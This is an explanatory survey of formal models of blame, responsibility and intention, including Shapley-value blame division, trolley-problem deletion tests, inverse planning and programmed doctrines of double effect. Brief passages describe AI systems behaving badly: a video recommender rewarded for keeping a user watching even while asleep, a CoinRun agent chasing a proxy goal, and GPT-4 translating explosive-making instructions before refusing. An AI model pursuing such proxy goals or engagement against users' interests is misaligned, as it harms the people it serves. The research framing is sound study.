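The firing squad is a small example of a general problem. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) gives a version in which 100 fishermen share a lake, and all the fish will die if at least ten of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each does too, and the fish die out. One fisherman's choice matters only if exactly nine of the others overfish. Even if he thought each of the others equally likely to overfish or hold back, the chance of that would be about three in a billion billion. Each fisherman therefore gets almost no blame, and the sum of all 100 scores is still almost zero. But if the program treats the fishermen as one agent that could have limited its catch, that agent's blame is close to 1.

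Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an older measure of responsibility, by Chockler and Halpern, might help. It counts how many other people would have to change their choices before one person's choice became decisive. If that number is k, the person's responsibility is 1/(1 + k). In a vote of 6 to 5, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In a vote of 11 to 0, five others would have to switch before one voter became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. The measure ignores what anyone would have had to give up to act differently.

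Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group's blame. They compare the probability of the bad outcome with what it would have been if the group had organised itself, for example by fining people who overfished, and reduce the difference according to how hard organising would have been. If the fishermen had no common language, coordinating might have been so hard that the group deserves little blame.

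Friedenberg and Halpern then divide the group's blame using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. A person's share is the average amount the group's blame rises when that person joins, taken over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time. They show that no other method distributes exactly the group's total, doesn't depend on how people are named, and gives more blame to anyone who contributes more to the blame of every subgroup. If 100 identical fishermen have a group blame of 0.9, each gets 0.009. These scores are still small, but they now add up to the group's blame.

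In one worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a good bill, and five members vote no. In the baseline case, a member who voted no believes that each of the others had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believes each colleague who joined in applying social pressure would have raised everyone's chance by five percentage points, at a cost of 100, and that changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000.

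| Change from the baseline | Group's blame | Her share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would have cost 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Pressure adds three points per person, not five | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others had a 40 per cent chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She voted yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

When pressure is less effective, the group's blame falls but hers rises slightly, because her vote matters more. Each row uses one member's beliefs and costs, so shares from different rows do not add up to a single total. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's own beliefs would be, and suggest using one member's beliefs or those society considers reasonable. They also report the philosopher David Cooper's objection that one cannot always divide collective responsibility among individuals, just as one cannot credit each ingredient with a fixed part of a stew's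 flavour.

### Later multi-agent models

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction. The cars crash unless at least one stops. Braking has a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop car 1 and a 60 per cent chance of failing to stop car 2. Neither car brakes, so they crash. If both had braked, the chance of a crash would have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

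Car 1's decision not to brake raises the chance of a collision from 0.12 to 0.6 if car 2 brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if car 2 does not. Car 1's responsibility is the average of those increases (0.48 and 0.8), which is 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.24 for car 2. Car 1's share is larger because it was better able to stop. The shares add up to 0.88, and neither car is responsible for the remaining 0.12, which they could not have avoided. Mu and Najib describe this as causal responsibility and do not claim to have formalised moral responsibility. They also show how to compute stable strategies for agents that weigh their own rewards against the responsibility they would bear.

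A fair division of blame can still give agents bad incentives. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams that make a series of decisions, and divides the gap between the team's performance and the best it could have achieved among the agents. It finds that under the Shapley value, an agent can receive more blame after switching to a policy that improves the team's performance. A related method, the Banzhaf index, can assign more total blame than the size of the gap.

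Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method of assigning blame can always distribute the whole shortfall among the agents while also treating equal contributors equally, clearing agents who contribute nothing and never increasing an agent's blame for improving the team's performance. Their own method leaves some of the shortfall unassigned, and it rules out extra blame for an improvement only when the improvement does not change which agents could have helped.

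They also consider a judge who has to estimate the agents' policies from data. In their simulations, treating the best estimate as correct typically led to too much blame. A more cautious method assigns each agent the lowest blame consistent with the data. No agent is then blamed too much, but the total blame assigned falls as uncertainty grows.

Developers face a similar problem when a team of language-model agents fails at a task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DCFA*, look for the earliest action whose correction would have turned failure into success. This is a "but for" test, so it has the same weakness as it did with Suzy and Billy. If two agents each make a mistake that is enough to ruin the task, the task still fails when only one mistake is corrected. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), a language model reads the log and estimates which correction would have helped, without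 trying it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a tool that reruns a step several times and measures how the outcomes change. For steps that interact, the tool uses the Shapley value, which could help when either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the failure.

### Learning the model from data

All these methods need probabilities, and some also need costs. The method in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) learns both from records of decisions and then applies Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. The records must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. Otherwise the program may mistake a correlation for an effect of the act. When the data contain no utilities, the program infers them by assuming that people more often choose options with higher expected utility.

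In one experiment, researchers surveyed people about trolley problems with strangers, friends, family or a pet on the tracks. They then used the program to calculate blame for a bystander who can divert a trolley from 100 people towards a group that may be the bystander's family. When the probability that the group was the family rose from 0.3 to 0.6, the blame for the family's deaths after diverting the trolley rose from 0.264 to 0.554. The blame for letting the 100 people die fell from 0.153 to 0.110, because saving them now meant a greater expected loss for the bystander.

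These changes go in the expected direction, but Hammond and Belle did not ask people to assign blame, so the experiment does not show that the numbers match human judgement. The assumption about utilities also did poorly in data from a management game with over 1,000 players. The strategies players reported using most often were not clearly the ones that made them happiest. Hammond and Belle suggest that players may have misreported their strategies or had too few rounds to learn which ones worked. If so, the frequency of a choice was a poor guide to its value in that game, and costs inferred from it would distort the blame scores.

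## Deciding which effects an agent intended

Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, a bystander who diverts the trolley is fully blameworthy for the one death, whether they wanted to save the five or had been hoping for a chance to kill the one. To tell these two cases apart, a program needs a definition of intention. Some researchers treat intention as a state of mind and write logical rules for it. Others compute it from the agent's choice, counting an effect as intended if the agent would not have acted without it.

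### Intention as a state of mind

The logical tradition draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described intentions by their role in planning. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises his view that an intention gives the agent a problem to solve, limits which other intentions the agent can adopt, and leads the agent to track whether the attempt is succeeding. Someone who intends to catch a nine o'clock train must work out how to reach the station, cannot also plan to be at a nine o'clock meeting, and will look for a taxi if the bus is late. But an agent need not intend every side effect it expects.

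In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque built a logic on these ideas, in which intention is "choice with commitment" and is defined using operators for beliefs and goals. Roughly, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe it, an agent intends an outcome if it has a plan that it justifiably believes will bring about the outcome, and did not intend the opposite before carrying out the plan.

Side effects are a problem for many logics of mental states. These logics have a rule that anyone who holds an attitude towards a statement also holds it towards whatever follows from that statement. In a standard example discussed in *Hyperintensional Intention* (Khaitovich and Özgün, 2025), a patient intends to have a tooth filled and knows that it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain. Applied to intention, the rule would imply that the patient intends the pain, and that the bystander in the side-track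 case intends the one person's death.

Khaitovich and Özgün argue that even a weaker rule, under which an agent who intends one statement also intends any equivalent statement, is too strong. Their example is a citizen who pays her taxes to avoid legal trouble, in a country where the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies. She knows that her taxes are paid exactly when the monarch spends them on ceremonies, yet she intends only to pay. They propose tying intention to the decision the agent faces. The citizen controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does with the money, so the ceremonies need not be part of her decision.

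A logic like this can check whether someone's intentions are coherent, for example by ruling out intending both an outcome and its opposite. But somebody has to tell the program what the agent was deciding and which outcomes would satisfy the agent, and an observer who has only seen a stranger throw a switch knows neither. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) add in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that these logics usually take intention as given and are hard to combine with statistical learning, which makes them a poor fit for judging machine-learning systems.

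### Deleting effects from a plan

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, start from the choice instead. They draw it as an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's decisions, the states of the world that those decisions affect, and the utilities that result. In the side-track case, the decision is whether to throw the switch. The states include which track the trolley takes, whom it hits and who dies. The program then follows four steps:

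1. Find the plan with the highest expected utility.
2. List the effects the agent foresees from that plan. If chance plays a part, use the single outcome for which utility multiplied by probability is highest.
3. Delete a set of these effects from the diagram and find the best plan again.
4. If the best plan has changed, and deleting a smaller part of the set would not have changed it, count the effects in the set as intended.

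Suppose the five people's survival is worth 5, the one person's death is worth −1, and the bystander's effort in throwing the switch is worth −0.1. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues include a small penalty of this kind so that an agent does nothing unless it has a reason to act. Leaving the switch alone always scores 0, so the bystander throws it whenever the table gives a positive score for doing so.

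| Effect deleted | Score for throwing the switch, side-track case | Score for throwing the switch, loop case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| The one person's death | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The trolley hitting the one person | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| What happens to the five | −1.1 | −1.1 |

In both the side-track and loop cases, the bystander intends to save the five, because without that effect the best plan is to do nothing. In the side-track case, hitting and killing the one person are side effects, since the bystander would throw the switch without them. In the loop case, the trolley reaches the five unless it hits the person on the loop. The bystander would have no reason to throw the switch without the hit, and therefore intends it.

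The deletion test resembles Thomson's, in which one removes the person and checks whether the rescue still works, but it depends on what the agent would have chosen, given the agent's own beliefs. If the side track did not loop back but the bystander believed it did, the rescue would have worked without the person there. Under Thomson's test, the bystander did not use the person, but under the deletion test, the bystander still intended to hit him.

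The test also applies to plans with several steps. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues describe a track with one person on the main line, five on a side track, and a second switch that can send the trolley from the side track onto an empty one. The best plan is to throw both switches so that nobody dies, although throwing the first looks monstrous on its own because it sends the trolley towards the five. The program infers that the agent intends to save all six. The researchers expected people to find the first act permissible for this reason, but left the case for later experiments.

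### Hitting without killing

According to the table, the bystander in the loop case intends to hit the person but not to kill him. If the person survived the collision, he would still have stopped the trolley, so his death adds nothing to the plan. This seems too generous to the bystander, who knows that a trolley heavy enough to kill five people will kill one. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because some effects are so close to the intended one that separating them seems like a trick. The reasoning behind the table's answer would also imply that Thomson's surgeon intends to take the visitor's organs but not to kill the visitor.

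Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that whether the bystander intends the death depends on how the modeller divides up events. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the bystander intends only the hit. If a single variable stands for both, the death stops the trolley in that model, so the bystander intends it. They consider the second model appropriate for an agent who cannot imagine hitting the person without killing him. This principle is reasonable, but an observer will rarely know what the agent could imagine, and agents would have a motive to describe their plans in very small pieces.

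The choice of variables can also change which effects count as intended in harmless cases. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a student who studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job. She values the grades and the job at 10 each, and the effort of studying at −1. Intuitively, she intends both the grades and the job. In the simplest model, though, she intends only the grades, because if they were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would have no reason to study. If the modeller adds a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, she also intends to get the job, although her motives haven't changed.

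Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues can partly avoid the problem in the loop case. They explain why people find throwing the switch less permissible there by appealing to an intention to harm, not specifically to kill, and being hit by a trolley is already a harm. This explanation helps only when the means is itself harmful.

### Comparing the act with a reference set

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner rewrite the test using structural equations. Instead of deleting an effect, their program grants it to the agent for free. It fixes the effect at the value it would have had under the chosen act, and asks whether some other act would then be at least as good. An agent who does a intends to affect a set of variables O if there is a set O′, containing O, for which

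EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′, with O′ fixed as it would be under a)

and no smaller part of O′ satisfies the same condition. The maximum runs over the acts a′ in a reference set, which the modeller chooses from the agent's alternatives.

The larger set O′ handles agents with more than one sufficient motive. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If he gains 50 from each death, the bomb is worth 100 to him. If the program grants him Rufus's death whether or not he plants the bomb, he gets 50 without planting it and 100 by planting it, so he still plants it to kill Sibella. The same holds if the program grants him only Sibella's death. A test that considered one death at a time would therefore imply that he intended neither. Once the program grants both deaths, he has no reason to plant the bomb, so he intends both.

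The condition about smaller sets prevents the opposite mistake of counting a side effect as intended. Suppose Louis gains 100 from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. Granting both deaths still removes his reason to plant the bomb, but so does granting Rufus's death alone. The program therefore leaves Sibella's death out of the intended effects and treats it as a side effect.

The reference set matters when there are more than two options. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, and programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics. Each programme has an overhead of 1, so programme 1 is worth 8, programme 2 is worth 6 and doing nothing is worth 0. Daniel chooses programme 1. The table gives the value his other options would have if some of programme 1's effects happened anyway.

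| Effects granted | Programme 2 | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Five schools | 9 | 5 |
| Four clinics | 5 | 4 |
| Five schools and four clinics | 8 | 9 |

If the reference set contains both alternatives, granting the five schools is enough to make Daniel switch, because programme 2 is then worth 9. The smallest sufficient set contains only the schools, so the program classifies his support for the clinics as unintended, although he cares about the clinics as much as the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, the program must grant both effects to make him switch, so it sensibly classifies both as intended.

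Comparing an act only with doing nothing can miss part of what the agent intended. Suppose an agent can either save George, or save Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes. The agent values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and the effort of either rescue subtracts 1, so saving George is worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5. If saving George is compared with doing nothing, the agent intends only to save George, but if it is compared with saving Tom and Jim, the agent also intends to protect the shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore suggest including the act that society regards as moral among the alternatives compared.

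The reference set raises the same difficulty as the baseline in definitions of harm. The modeller can get different results by choosing different comparisons, and there is no general rule for choosing among them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that people may disagree about the right model. A designer who uses their definition should at least fix the reference set before looking at the verdict.

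Their definition has a second stage because an agent can intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with. A doctor who performs a risky operation for lung cancer intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the doctor did not intend that. So the program counts as intended only the best value that the agent thinks possible, in this case survival. This can sound odd when the chances are poor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win five million dollars, but we would hardly say that they intend to.

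### Inferring the aim from the act

The program described so far is given the agent's utilities. An observer usually has to infer them from the agent's actions, a method called inverse planning. A bystander who diverts the trolley from two strangers onto their own brother may value all lives equally, or may want the brother dead.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues handle this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

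P(I, D, N | A) ∝ P(D, N) × P(I | D, N) × P(A | I)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer rescales the results to add up to 1. A is the act, I the intention, D the agent's desires and N the norm the agent follows, either that all lives count equally or that loved ones count for more. P(D, N) is what the observer believes about desires and norms before seeing the act. P(I | D, N) comes from planning, since the agent's desires and norm determine a best plan, and the deletion test identifies the agent's intentions from that plan.

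Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.45 that the bystander values all lives equally, 0.5 that the bystander puts the brother first, and 0.05 that the bystander wants the brother dead. Someone who puts the brother first would not have thrown the switch, so the observer can rule out that motive. The remaining probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.9 for valuing lives equally and 0.1 for wanting the brother dead. The probability that the bystander wants the brother dead has doubled, but valuing lives equally is still much more likely because it started out more likely.

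The exact calculation becomes impractical with more possible desires, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use random sampling. The program draws a set of desires and a norm, works out what an agent who had them would do, and keeps the sample only if the result matches the observed act. The estimated probability that the agent intended to kill is the share of kept samples in which the agent has that intention.

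### The 2015 experiment

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model on 100 people recruited online. Each participant read versions of the side-track case in which a man called Hank throws the switch. The stories covered 11 combinations of people on the two tracks. Each track held either Hank's brother or one, two or five strangers, and at least one track held a single person. Participants said whether throwing the switch was morally permissible, whether Hank did it in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he did it in order not to kill those on the main track. They also used a slider to show whether they thought Hank valued all lives equally or valued only his loved ones.

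The researchers compared three models of permissibility:

- The intention-only model uses the probability that Hank did not intend harm. It turns this probability, x, into a permissibility score with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−7(x − 0.7))).
- The lives-only model uses the number of lives saved minus the number lost, d, with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3d)).
- The full model adds 0.8 times the first score to 0.2 times the second.

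For example, if Hank saves five people but one dies, and the probability that he intended harm is 0.1, the intention score is 0.80 and the lives score is 0.77, so the full model gives about 0.80. If he saves one person but five die, and the probability that he intended harm is 0.5, the intention score is 0.20 and the lives score is 0.23, so the full model gives about 0.20.

People found throwing the switch more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. For the same number of lives saved, they found killing the brother less permissible than killing a stranger. In every combination, they were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill. They most often inferred an intention to kill when throwing the switch saved no more people than it killed, or when the brother was on the side track. The full model's predictions correlated with people's average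 answers at R = 0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

The stories with the brother are the best evidence that counting lives is not enough. Whether someone kills a stranger or his own brother to save five strangers, the net number of lives saved is the same, so the lives-only model has to score the two cases alike, but people judged them differently. A model that infers intentions can explain the difference, because someone who kills his own brother arouses more suspicion.

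The high correlation is limited evidence for the model. Eleven combinations of people on a single track layout are few for a model with five adjustable parameters, as well as the constants in its formulas. Correlation also doesn't reflect some kinds of error, so predictions that were all 0.2 too high would correlate just as well. The researchers did not report testing the fitted model on new combinations. A reduced version with three parameters, which did not include the 0.8 weight, still reached R = 0.95. The experiment therefore gives little reason to treat 0.8 as a measurement of how much people care about intention.

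The experiment also did not test the distinction that the deletion test was designed to capture. Every story had the layout of the side-track case, so harm to the person on the side track was never a means of saving the others. For the loop case, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on earlier findings that people judge throwing the switch less permissible there than in the side-track case. Their model predicts a difference in the same direction, but they did not test its size.

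### Assuming good intentions

Inverse planning depends on what the observer believes beforehand, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set a low prior probability that Hank wanted anyone dead. In *Presumed Innocent?*, Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) tested whether people make such an assumption. About 170 adults read that a man threw a switch, saving five people and killing one. Some read nothing about his aim, others that he wanted to save the five, and others that he wanted to kill the one. In a second experiment of about the same size, the switch saved one person and killed five.

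| Aim given in the story | Saved five, killed one: "to save" | Saved five, killed one: permissible | Saved one, killed five: "to save" | Saved one, killed five: permissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 72% | 95% | 30% |
| To save | 98% | 78% | 98% | 35% |
| To kill | 33% | 49% | 18% | 18% |

People who knew nothing about the man's aim answered almost exactly like those who had read that it was good. In the first experiment, an observer could explain his action without presuming good will, because a man who wanted deaths could have left the switch alone and let five people die. The second experiment rules out that explanation. Throwing the switch there caused a net loss of four lives, yet 95 per cent still said he threw it to save the one. Most of them considered the act impermissible despite the good intention.

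Children seem to make the same assumption. Levine and colleagues told 133 children aged three to six about a girl who puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies but sends it to another child's cookie. When the story did not mention her aim, 66 per cent said she had not made that child sad on purpose. The figure was 60 per cent when the story gave her a good aim and 14 per cent when it gave her a bad one.

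The adults had to choose between "to save" and "to kill". This may exaggerate how trusting they were, because someone who thought a good aim 60 per cent likely would still pick "to save". Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues asked about the two aims separately, so a participant could say yes to both, and they found more suspicion when flipping the switch killed more people than it saved.

A program meant to reproduce human judgement should probably include this presumption. In a program that screens for fraud or sabotage, the presumption could be a serious mistake, because people who mean harm often choose acts that also do some good. Levine and colleagues expect the presumption to weaken when observers know about the agent's history or motives, and they note that most of their participants came from fairly stable and non-violent homes. A designer would do better to estimate the prior from the setting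 where the program will be used than to copy it from people's responses to trolley stories.

### Side effects that the law treats as intended

Criminal law needs a definition of intention that people cannot evade by describing their aims narrowly. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, tests the two definitions above on a case from the Law Commission of England and Wales. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on board to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die. The owner would not plant the bomb if the insurance money were available anyway, but would still plant it if the deaths could be prevented. Under both definitions, therefore, the owner does not intend the deaths.

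In law, oblique intent covers side effects that the agent knew were virtually certain. In Ashton's formal version, an agent obliquely intends a side effect if its probability exceeds a threshold, either given the act or assuming that the agent's plan succeeds. The second condition applies to an owner whose bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, because the passengers will probably live but are certain to die if the plan succeeds.

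Ashton's definition does not require knowing how much the agent values the side effect, which makes it easier to apply to a stranger. It also avoids much of the problem of closeness, because if the hit makes the death virtually certain, it no longer matters whether the two are separate variables. However, the one person's death is just as certain in the side-track case as in the loop case, so the bystander obliquely intends it in both. A machine that treated oblique and direct intent alike could not use intent to distinguish the two cases, and would have to excuse the bystander on other grounds.

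Ashton's companion paper, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), gives less formal definitions that do not depend on how an AI system works. In Ward and colleagues' summary, an agent can intend only effects that it foresees, though they need not be likely. It can intend a result that it fails to achieve, and if it intends an end, it also intends the necessary means. These conditions fit legal practice well, but a court or regulator must still find out what a particular system foresaw.

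### Intentions of learning systems

Ward and colleagues try to solve that problem for systems trained by machine learning. They keep the test of whether the agent would act differently if an effect were guaranteed, but change what counts as the intended outcome. Their example is a program that recommends videos and gains utility when the user keeps watching. Suppose its utility is highest when the user falls asleep with the app running, which the program cannot influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count only the best possible outcome as intended, so their definition implies that the program intends the user to "watch" while asleep and does not intend to keep an awake user watching.

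To correct this, Ward and colleagues consider each set of circumstances separately and take an outcome as given only in those where it gave the agent a reason to act. If the user would fall asleep whatever the program recommended, taking that outcome as given makes no difference, so the program did not intend it. They prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision was an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world.

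Ward and colleagues also offer a version that does not require the agent's utilities. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and watches whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, the outcome was at least part of the reason for the original behaviour. They apply this to CoinRun, a video game in which the player should collect a coin. Researchers had trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in varied places, did change course, which suggests that it had intended to get the coin.

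The method is less reliable for language models. Ward and colleagues told OpenAI's GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said "banana" but continued if the user said "apple", as expected if it intended only "banana". In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive. When the researchers added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. It more likely refused because the added sentence named the explosive than because it had intended to teach the user to make a bomb, which is what the test implies if taken literally. An experimenter can guarantee an outcome for a language model only by changing the text, and the new text may affect the model in other ways.

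Even in a clean experiment, many systems pass the behavioural test for intention. A thermostat seems to pass because it switches off the heating if somebody guarantees that the room is warm. Ward and colleagues say that the label of intention fits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent. They prove that their two definitions agree for any agent that would choose the best policy after every change in its environment and that switches policy only when it gains by doing so. It is unclear how far language models behave like this.

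Some learning systems have no model of the world. In model-free reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which act to choose in each situation, but it cannot predict what the act will do. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that such a program can still have intentions, much as people act intentionally out of habit. Its training rewarded certain results, and it acts as it does because of those results. They conclude that one should judge its intent together with its training environment. This convincingly explains what the behaviour is for, but it attributes much of the foresight to the training process rather than the program, and so perhaps to the people who designed that process.

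Another approach measures how effectively an agent's behaviour brings about an outcome. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) introduces an "intention-quotient", which a 2025 thesis, *Towards Responsible AI*, develops further. The quotient compares the agent's chance of reaching the outcome with the chances under the best and worst policies for reaching it. If a car could have hit a pedestrian with a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and its actual policy gave 0.8, it behaved much as one would expect of a car trying to hit the pedestrian. The measure alone cannot distinguish aims from side effects. In the side-track case, for example, throwing the switch is the best possible policy both for saving the five people and for killing the one.

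Some recent proposals use the word "intent" for something broader. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) would score AI systems from 0 to 4 on foresight, purpose, self-initiated action, persistence and coherence, and average the scores. The average is meant to show how closely people should supervise a system, but nobody has yet validated it, and it does not identify which effects the system intended. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal proposal, comes closer by treating a system's goals as evidence of a guilty state of mind. A reward function built to get around copyright protection would be direct evidence of an intent to infringe. This works when the designers have written the goal down, but intent is rarely so clear for side effects of a legitimate goal.

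### Agents who do not choose the best plan

Most of these definitions assume that agents maximise expected utility, but people often do not. Someone on a diet may eat a slice of cake while believing that it would be better not to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner count an act as intended only if its expected utility is at least as high as that of the alternatives. If the dieter's belief reflects their utilities, this definition makes eating the cake unintended, like a slip of the hand. A modeller could reply that the dieter must have valued the cake more. But if modellers always infer utilities that justify the act, they can never conclude that someone acted against their own judgement.

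Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues allow for some error by multiplying the value of each track by random noise, but the simulated agent then chooses the best plan for the noisy values. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people do not have complete probabilities and utilities in their heads, and that it is not certain they ought to maximise expected utility. They suggest trying other decision rules, such as choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. The test could work in much the same way with such a rule, since it depends only on what the agent would have chosen if an effect had been guaranteed. The observer would then have to infer both the agent's decision rule and its desires, and a single act is rarely enough evidence for both.

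## Permissibility rules that test intentions and consequences together

A program that represents an act's effects and which of them the agent intends still needs a rule for deciding whether the act is permissible. Several research groups have programmed the doctrine of double effect, a rule with roots in Catholic theology. It permits an act with both good and bad effects if the agent does not intend the bad effects, does not use them to bring about the good ones, and does enough good to outweigh them. Philosophers often illustrate it with two bombing raids that kill the same number of civilians. The doctrine may permit a pilot to destroy an arms factory knowing that people living nearby will die, but it does not permit a pilot to kill civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender.

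The doctrine suits programmers because it tests intentions and consequences separately. They don't have to weigh a bad intention against a number of lives, as they would if both went into a single score, and the program can report which test an act failed. The doctrine also fits many people's judgements. In a 2007 study by Marc Hauser and colleagues, cited in Pereira and Saptawijaya's *Bridging Two Realms of Machine Ethics*, people from varied backgrounds judged trolley cases consistently with the doctrine, although most could not justify their answers.

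### The doctrine as a set of conditions

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, turn the doctrine into conditions that an automated theorem prover can check. Their logic can express facts that change over time, as well as what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An act passes if it meets five conditions:

1. **Not forbidden.** The program cannot prove that the agent ought not to perform the act in this situation.
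2. **Net benefit.** The program adds up the utility of everything the act brings about, subtracts the utility of everything it ends, and does this for each moment up to a chosen horizon. The total must exceed a positive threshold, γ.
3. **A good aim.** The agent intends at least one good effect, and the act would still have a net benefit above γ without the good effects the agent did not intend.
4. **No bad aim.** The program cannot prove that the agent intends any bad effect.
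5. **No bad means.** No bad effect is a means to a good one.

The condition about good aims stops an agent from justifying an act by a benefit the agent did not intend. Suppose a bystander throws the switch only to save a dog on the main track, and this also saves the five people there. Their survival does not count, so the act is permissible only if saving the dog outweighs the death on the side track.

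Two of the conditions depend on what the program fails to prove, so an act can pass because nobody entered the relevant prohibition or because the program has no information about the agent's intentions.

To test whether a bad effect is a means to a good one, the program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. If it does, the bad effect is only a side effect. This is close to Thomson's test of imagining that the person on the track had ceased to exist.

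Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the test gives odd results when the two effects involve the same object. If someone hits a window with a bat, the program removes the window as well as the bat, so the window can no longer break. The same flaw would affect much of medicine. When a dentist fills a tooth, the pain and the repaired tooth both belong to the patient. Removing the patient also removes the repair, so the test would classify the pain as a means to the repair and forbid the filling.

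Their informal statement of the doctrine has one more condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation and cannot avoid the act. They left it out of the formal version because it requires counterfactual reasoning that is hard to compute. But suppose the bystander in the side-track case could also save everyone by stopping the trolley with an emergency brake. Throwing the switch would still meet all five formal conditions, because none of them requires comparing the act with a harmless alternative.

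### The side-track and loop cases

Suppose the five people's survival is worth 5, the one person's death is worth −1 and γ is 0.5. In both cases, throwing the switch is not forbidden in itself, the net benefit is 4, and the bystander aims to save the five, not to kill anyone. The cases differ only on the condition about means. As under Thomson's test, the rescue depends on the one person only in the loop case, so the doctrine forbids throwing the switch there but permits it in the side-track case.

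Removing the whole person also avoids the problem of closeness. Under the deletion test described earlier, the bystander in the loop case intends to hit the man but not to kill him. When the man is removed, the hit and the death disappear together, so the program classifies the death as a means.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord compared the side-track case with the footbridge case, in which the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing someone in front of it. Both versions had two people in danger instead of five. The program permitted throwing the switch. It forbade pushing, which failed only the condition about means. They did not simulate the loop case, which would be a cleaner test because pushing a person differs from throwing a switch in other ways too.

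Many philosophers think the bystander in the loop case may throw the switch, so Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect. It distinguishes acting *in order that* something happens from acting *because* it will happen. A host might give a party because the guests will help to clean up, but not in order to get them to clean up. Similarly, the bystander may throw the switch because the trolley will hit the man and stop, but not in order to hit him.

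Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say their conditions already cover triple effect, which allows harm as a means as long as the agent does not explicitly intend it. Applying triple effect amounts to dropping the condition about means and keeping the one about bad aims. But pushing the man off the footbridge failed only the condition about means, so their program would then permit the push too, unless someone added a statement that the pusher intends the trolley to hit the man.

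Pereira and Saptawijaya handle triple effect with two counterfactual questions. They compare the loop case with a variant in which the looping track is empty until the agent pushes a man onto it.

| Case | Would the five have died if the trolley had not hit the man? | Would the trolley have missed him if nobody had pushed him? | Double effect | Triple effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-track | No | Not needed | Permits | Permits |
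| Loop | Yes | No, he was already there | Forbids | Permits |
| Loop with a push | Yes | Yes | Forbids | Forbids |

These verdicts match Kamm's, and Pereira and Saptawijaya report that Hauser's participants also accepted diverting the trolley in the loop case. However, the second question is about how the man came to be on the track, while Kamm's distinction is about the agent's reasons. A bystander who threw the switch in order to hit a man already on the loop would pass this test, although the doctrine of triple effect should forbid it.

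### Other ways to program the doctrine

In an early version from 2007, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote each trolley case as a logic program. One constraint ruled out intentional killing, and a preference rule then discarded the options with worse consequences. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming* (2015), Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia object that the programmers had labelled each killing as intentional or unintentional by hand. The program did not derive why pushing someone differs from throwing a switch, and each new case needed a new program.

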